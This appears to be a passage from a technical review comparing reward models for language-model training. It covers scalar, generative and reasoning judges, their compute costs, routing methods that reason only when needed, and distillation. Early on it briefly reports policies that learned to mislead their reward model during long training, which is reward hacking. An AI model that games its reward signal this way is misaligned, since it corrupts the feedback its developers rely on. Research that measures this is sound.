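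RightDiff would be a good test of whether sound reasoning makes a judge more useful, because its training rewards the reasons as well as the verdict. A version rewarded only for correct verdicts reached them without the right evidence far more often (21.6%, compared with 5.1% for the full method). But Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on that version, so it remains unclear whether correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons harm policy training.

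In *SHE* (Jiao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the difference between the two kinds of reward was smaller still. The policy grades, in five steps, how well a product on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, matches a customer's search. Ordinary GRPO on the grades scored 77.04 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each relevance class equally. Adding a scalar reward model raised this to 77.31, and adding a generative one instead raised it to 77.66. The 0.35-point difference could be chance, because the sampling error of an ordinary accuracy near this level is about 0.4 points on a test of about 13,000 items.

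The design may also have limited what a better reward model could achieve. In the study, the first four steps earn at most 0.2 points each, and a correct final grade, which the researchers can check against a label, earns 1.0. The researchers graded the policy against relevance labels rather than with a language model, so it couldn't have raised its score by misleading a judge. Jiao and colleagues don't say who supplied the labels for this test.

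In *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a scalar and a generative reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on the same labelled preferences scored 76.0% and 79.2% respectively on RM-Bench. A reasoning judge that also learned from 1.5 million unlabelled examples scored 85.7%. The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, using PPE problems whose answers a program could check. On programming problems, an existing 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model made markedly worse choices as the number of candidate answers increased, while the new reasoning judge did not.

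Because checking programs determined success, this is better evidence of resistance to over-optimization than a high score from another judge. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the judge had far more training data than the Skywork model. Best-of-N selection with about 30 candidates also puts much less pressure on a reward model than the training Liu and colleagues ran, in which policies learned to mislead the reward model after hundreds of steps.

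## Costs, and methods that reason only when needed

In reinforcement learning, a reward model judges new answers at every step, so longer judgments increase the compute needed for the whole run. Suppose a developer wants to judge eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The judge with the longest reasoning in Liu and colleagues' length experiment averaged 982 tokens per judgment, and the table uses that length for every reasoned judgment, including comparisons of two answers.

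| Method | Judgments | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8,000 | None |
| Direct judge, pointwise | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Reasoning judge, knockout tournament | 7,000 | 6.9 million |
| Reasoning judge, pointwise | 8,000 | 7.9 million |
| Reasoning judge, all 28 pairs per prompt | 28,000 | 27.5 million |
| The same, in both orders | 56,000 | 55.0 million |
| Reasoning judge, pointwise, 32 votes | 256,000 | 251.4 million |

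All these methods have to read the question and the answers, but a GPU can process that text in parallel. A scalar model needs only one such pass per answer, while a reasoning judge then writes its text one token at a time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM took 0.12 seconds to give a verdict directly and 27 seconds when it reasoned first. Run one after another, 8,000 judgments would take about 16 minutes without reasoning and 60 hours with it. Running many judgments in parallel shortens both times.

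Routing reduces compute by using reasoning for only some of the pairs. Distillation can reduce it further by training a direct judge to reproduce a reasoning judge's scores. A third approach, which mainly improves accuracy, keeps the reasoning and passes it to a scalar head.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a pairwise scalar model with DeepSeek-R1. They trained the scalar model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs. For each new pair, the scalar model estimates the difference in reward and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, R1 judges the pair instead.

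A reward model can be unsure because people would disagree about a pair or because the pair is unlike its training data. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar pairs, but it can't settle a real difference in taste. The researchers therefore use a measure of unfamiliarity:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features the model computes for the pair, and λ is a scaling constant. The matrix Σ, computed after training, makes φᵀΣφ small for combinations of features that were common in the training data and large for rare ones. When a pair's combination of features was common in the training data, u is close to 1.

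| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

With 44.1% of RM-Bench's pairs sent to R1, accuracy rose by 24 points on both maths and code, 6 on chat and 1.5 on safety. R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs, so comparing methods by number of calls overstates the router's advantage. The router needed 3,007 seconds at this setting, compared with 2,615 for random routing. Interpolating between the results for random routing suggests that it would reach about 78.5% accuracy in the same time as the router, which reduces the router's lead from 4.8 points to 3.4.

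The researchers then used the router to train a Llama policy with RLOO. The policy wrote four answers per prompt, and each answer's advantage was its average estimated difference from the other three. When R1 judged a pair, the researchers converted its verdict into a difference of log((1 − ε)/ε) for a win, the negative of that for a loss and 0 for a tie, where ε is a small number. If ε were 0.01, a win would count as 4.6, while a typical difference from the scalar model might be 0.8, so a few pairs routed to R1 could strongly influence training.

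The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the scalar model alone and 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending R1 a similar share of pairs chosen at random gave 28.5%. But sending it 6% or 9% at random gave 26.5% and 27.7%, below the scalar model alone, even though R1 is the more accurate judge on both benchmarks. Chance or the conversion of R1's verdicts may explain those drops. The larger drop, 1.6 points, is about the same size as the router's 1.7-point gain. The researchers didn't train a policy with R1 judging every pair, so it's unclear how much of the possible improvement the router achieved.

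### Using the judge's own confidence

F/S-RM combines a fast mode and a reasoning mode in one model. In the fast mode, the model judges directly by naming answer A or B in its first token, although Wu and colleagues describe this mode as scalar-style. They first trained the model to give these verdicts, then used GRPO to train its reasoning. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the model to reasoning, and it can reuse its earlier processing of the question and answers.

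The model decides whether to reason from two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other is higher when the most likely tokens besides A and B are very improbable. The model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average for correct verdicts in training. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the threshold for the gap is 0.642. If A has a probability of 0.85 and B 0.15, the gap is 0.70 and the model keeps its direct verdict. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the gap is 0.50, so the model reasons if the other measure is also below its threshold.

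| Benchmark | Always direct | Always reasoning | Mixed | Tokens saved by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |

Reasoning only when needed keeps almost all the accuracy of always reasoning, but it saves few tokens on the hardest benchmark. A rule that uses only the gap between A and B saves 41% of tokens on average, with a mean accuracy of 84.1%. The double rule, which adds a second measure, saves 22.5% and reaches 84.3%, so the second measure may not be worth the extra tokens.

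The researchers report that the router catches 95.8% of the direct mode's errors that reasoning would correct. This is partly because it sends 61% of all items to reasoning, so even a random router with that budget would catch about 61%. (The paper's tables disagree on the number of such errors: one gives 1,523, and the counts in another add up to 1,803.)

Reasoning also doesn't always help when confidence is low. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% with direct verdicts and 61.9% with reasoning, yet the router used reasoning for 97% of the questions. Confidence can drop because the model lacks a fact, and the router sends those questions to reasoning too.

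Wu and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would reach 90.3% on JudgeBench and see this as room for improvement, though much of that improvement may be unattainable. If two judges each flipped a coin, always picking the one that happened to be right would give 75% accuracy, but no router could learn to do this.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by agreement between samples. Its system, E-GRM, generates five short answers and accepts the most common one if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. The scoring model is trained both to predict quality ratings and to score better chains above worse ones by a set margin.

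Agreement among five samples is stronger evidence on a maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers, than on a choice between two responses. Random guessing would split five pairwise verdicts 5–0 or 4–1 in 37.5% of cases. The main efficiency test used problems from MATH, so it provides little evidence of how well the rule works for pairwise verdicts.

The claimed savings are also too high. The paper reports 62% less waiting time and 49% less computation on MATH, but in its ablation, selective reasoning cuts waiting time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%) and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%). The 49% is the increase from 15.7 to 23.4. Accuracy was 78.4% with selective reasoning and 75.2% when the model always reasoned.

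E-GRM's benchmark scores can't count as evidence until someone explains why they match RM-R1's so closely. All 39 of its scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench are within 0.4 points of those Wu and colleagues list for RM-R1 models of the same sizes. Xue and colleagues cite RM-R1 but leave it out of their comparison tables.

### Learning where reasoning pays off

A router can also learn from examples which pairs benefit from reasoning. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, where reasoning helped mainly on maths and code, Zhang and colleagues introduce such a router, called RACER. They first had Qwen3 judge each training pair in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router receives a numerical summary of the question and both answers, and outputs the probability of using the reasoning mode. Its basic objective is

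maximize average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

where a non-reasoning judgment costs 1. A router that meets the budget in training may exceed it later, because the cost of reasoning varies with the data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens on one safety dataset, 4.7 times as many on a set of misleading pairs and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions. With a budget of 2, a router could reason on about 42% of the safety pairs. The same share on the misleading pairs would cost about 2.5.

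RACER therefore plans for a worse mix of data than it saw in training. It considers every reweighting of the training pairs within a fixed KL divergence of the original mix, and uses the least favourable one for accuracy and for cost separately. The worst-case weights have a simple form:

weight for accuracy ∝ e^((mean accuracy − accuracy on this pair)/τ)

weight for cost ∝ e^((cost of this pair − mean cost)/τ)

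A smaller τ makes the router more cautious by giving more weight to errors and high costs. If the router gets three of four pairs right and τ = 1, each correct pair has a weight of 17.5% and the wrong one 47.5%, instead of 25% each. If four judgments cost 1, 1, 4 and 10 and τ = 5, the weighted average cost is about 7.1 instead of 4, and the router has to keep that higher figure within the budget.

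Training alternates between updating the router and updating λ, the penalty on computation. The router update maximizes weighted accuracy minus λ times weighted computation, plus a small bonus for keeping the router's choices random. The penalty should rise when the router exceeds its budget, though the paper's printed formula for λ omits the budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a unique solution if the set of possible routers is convex. The neural network in their main experiments doesn't meet that condition, but they say the result extends to such routers with an added error term.

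On the three benchmarks, with a computation budget of 4, RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three existing routers. For the largest model, part of that lead may come from using more computation, because RACER used 3.9 on average and the runner-up used 3.4. In a separate test with the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the budget from 2 to 3 improved accuracy from 85.5% to 86.7%, but raising it to 4 brought no further improvement.

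In a smaller experiment where the test data needed more computation than the training data, the cautious reweighting kept the router within its computation budget, as intended, but lowered its accuracy. The main benchmark comparison doesn't include a version without the reweighting, so it doesn't show how much the reweighting contributes there.

### A scalar head that reads the reasoning

LatentRM, the system in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), keeps the reasoning but replaces the judge's written mark with a score from a scalar model. The generator and the scalar model both start from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The generator reads all the answers to a prompt, writes criteria, assesses each answer and marks it out of ten. The scalar model then reads the whole text and produces its own score for each answer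 at the point where the written mark would begin. For the 1,000 prompts in the cost example, the generator would write 1,000 texts instead of 8,000, but each would have to cover eight answers.

Both parts learn from the same quantity, the probability that the scalar scores give to the correct ranking. The scalar model learns to raise it directly. The generator's reward is the logarithm of this probability minus the average logarithm over eight texts written for the same prompt. Suppose two texts both favour the answer people chose, but the scalar model gives that answer a probability of 90% after reading the first and 60% after reading the second. If these were the only two samples, the first would receive +0.20 and the second −0.20, whereas a reward for correct verdicts would treat them as equal.

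This objective averages the logarithm over possible reasoning, the shortcut that fails in Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization. In LatentRM, the average is a valid lower bound because a single reasoning text covers all the answers and yields one probability for the whole ranking.

The researchers trained four kinds of reward model on the same 43,000 examples. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

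| Reward model | Kendall's τ on similar data | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | PPE maths | PPE instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no reasoning | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Generative, written marks | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 52.3% |
| Reasoning read by a scalar model, separate rewards | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% | 92.2% | 56.3% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 55.4% |

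The second and third rows use the same kind of reward for the reasoning, so most of the 7.9-point gain between them on PPE seems to come from replacing written marks with scalar scores. However, the combined system also has a second trained model. In a single run, training both parts toward one goal added only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. On PPE's instruction-following questions, the plain scalar model was still the most accurate by almost eight points.

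They also trained policies on each reward model for 100 steps and used Qwen3.7-Plus to compare the results. After adjustment for length, LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons with the scalar model's policy and 56.9% with the untrained policy. It won 51.5% and 52.0% against the policies from the other two reward models. With about 1,000 comparisons each, these last two win rates are too close to 50% to rule out chance. The evidence for adding reasoning to a scalar model is therefore clearer than the evidence for this way of training it.

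### Reasoning during training only

Distillation can train a judge to score without writing out any reasoning. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter teacher to reason about a generated image and then assign probabilities to the possible scores, separately for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to match these probabilities from the prompt and image alone. The student's final score is the mean of its predicted distribution.

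| Reward model | Parameters | Reasons when judging | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human scores | 27B | No | 81.4% |
| RewardDance | 27B | No | 84.3% |
| Z-Reward teacher | 27B | Yes | 89.6% |
| Trained on human scores | 9B | No | 74.6% |
| Trained like the teacher | 9B | Yes | 84.0% |
| Z-Reward student | 9B | No | 88.6% |

The student outperforms a reasoning model of the same size and writes one token per score instead of about 750, so 8,000 scores take 8,000 tokens instead of about 6 million. The teacher still has to reason about every training example, but only once.

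This result suggests that reasoning can be more useful for producing training targets than for making each later judgment. It doesn't prove that the teacher's reasoning was necessary, because the researchers don't report a student trained on a non-reasoning teacher's probabilities. But the best non-reasoning 27-billion-parameter model scored 84.3%, so a student trained on its probabilities would have to outscore it by more than four points to match the reasoning teacher's student.

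It is uncertain how far the result applies to text. Jin and colleagues tested on their own annotated images, and judging a picture may take fewer consecutive steps than checking a long calculation. Reasoning at judging time should still help when a judge needs many consecutive steps, for example when an answer doesn't show its working.

A distilled judge may also fail when a policy starts to produce unfamiliar answers, as Liu and colleagues' direct judges did. Those judges were trained on a single score for each example. Z-Reward's student learned from the full set of probabilities, but it is unknown whether that extra information would prevent the failure in text.

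The image results are more encouraging. Jin and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Z-Image team, report using the student to train an image generator. Because the student scores images without sampling reasoning text, they could trace how changes to an image would affect its score and adjust the generator directly. Professional annotators compared images from the generator before and after this training on 400 prompts. The share of prompts on which they preferred the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the old one. These are the developers' own results, and they include no comparison with a generator trained using a different reward model, so they show that the distilled judge was useful but not that it was better than the alternatives.
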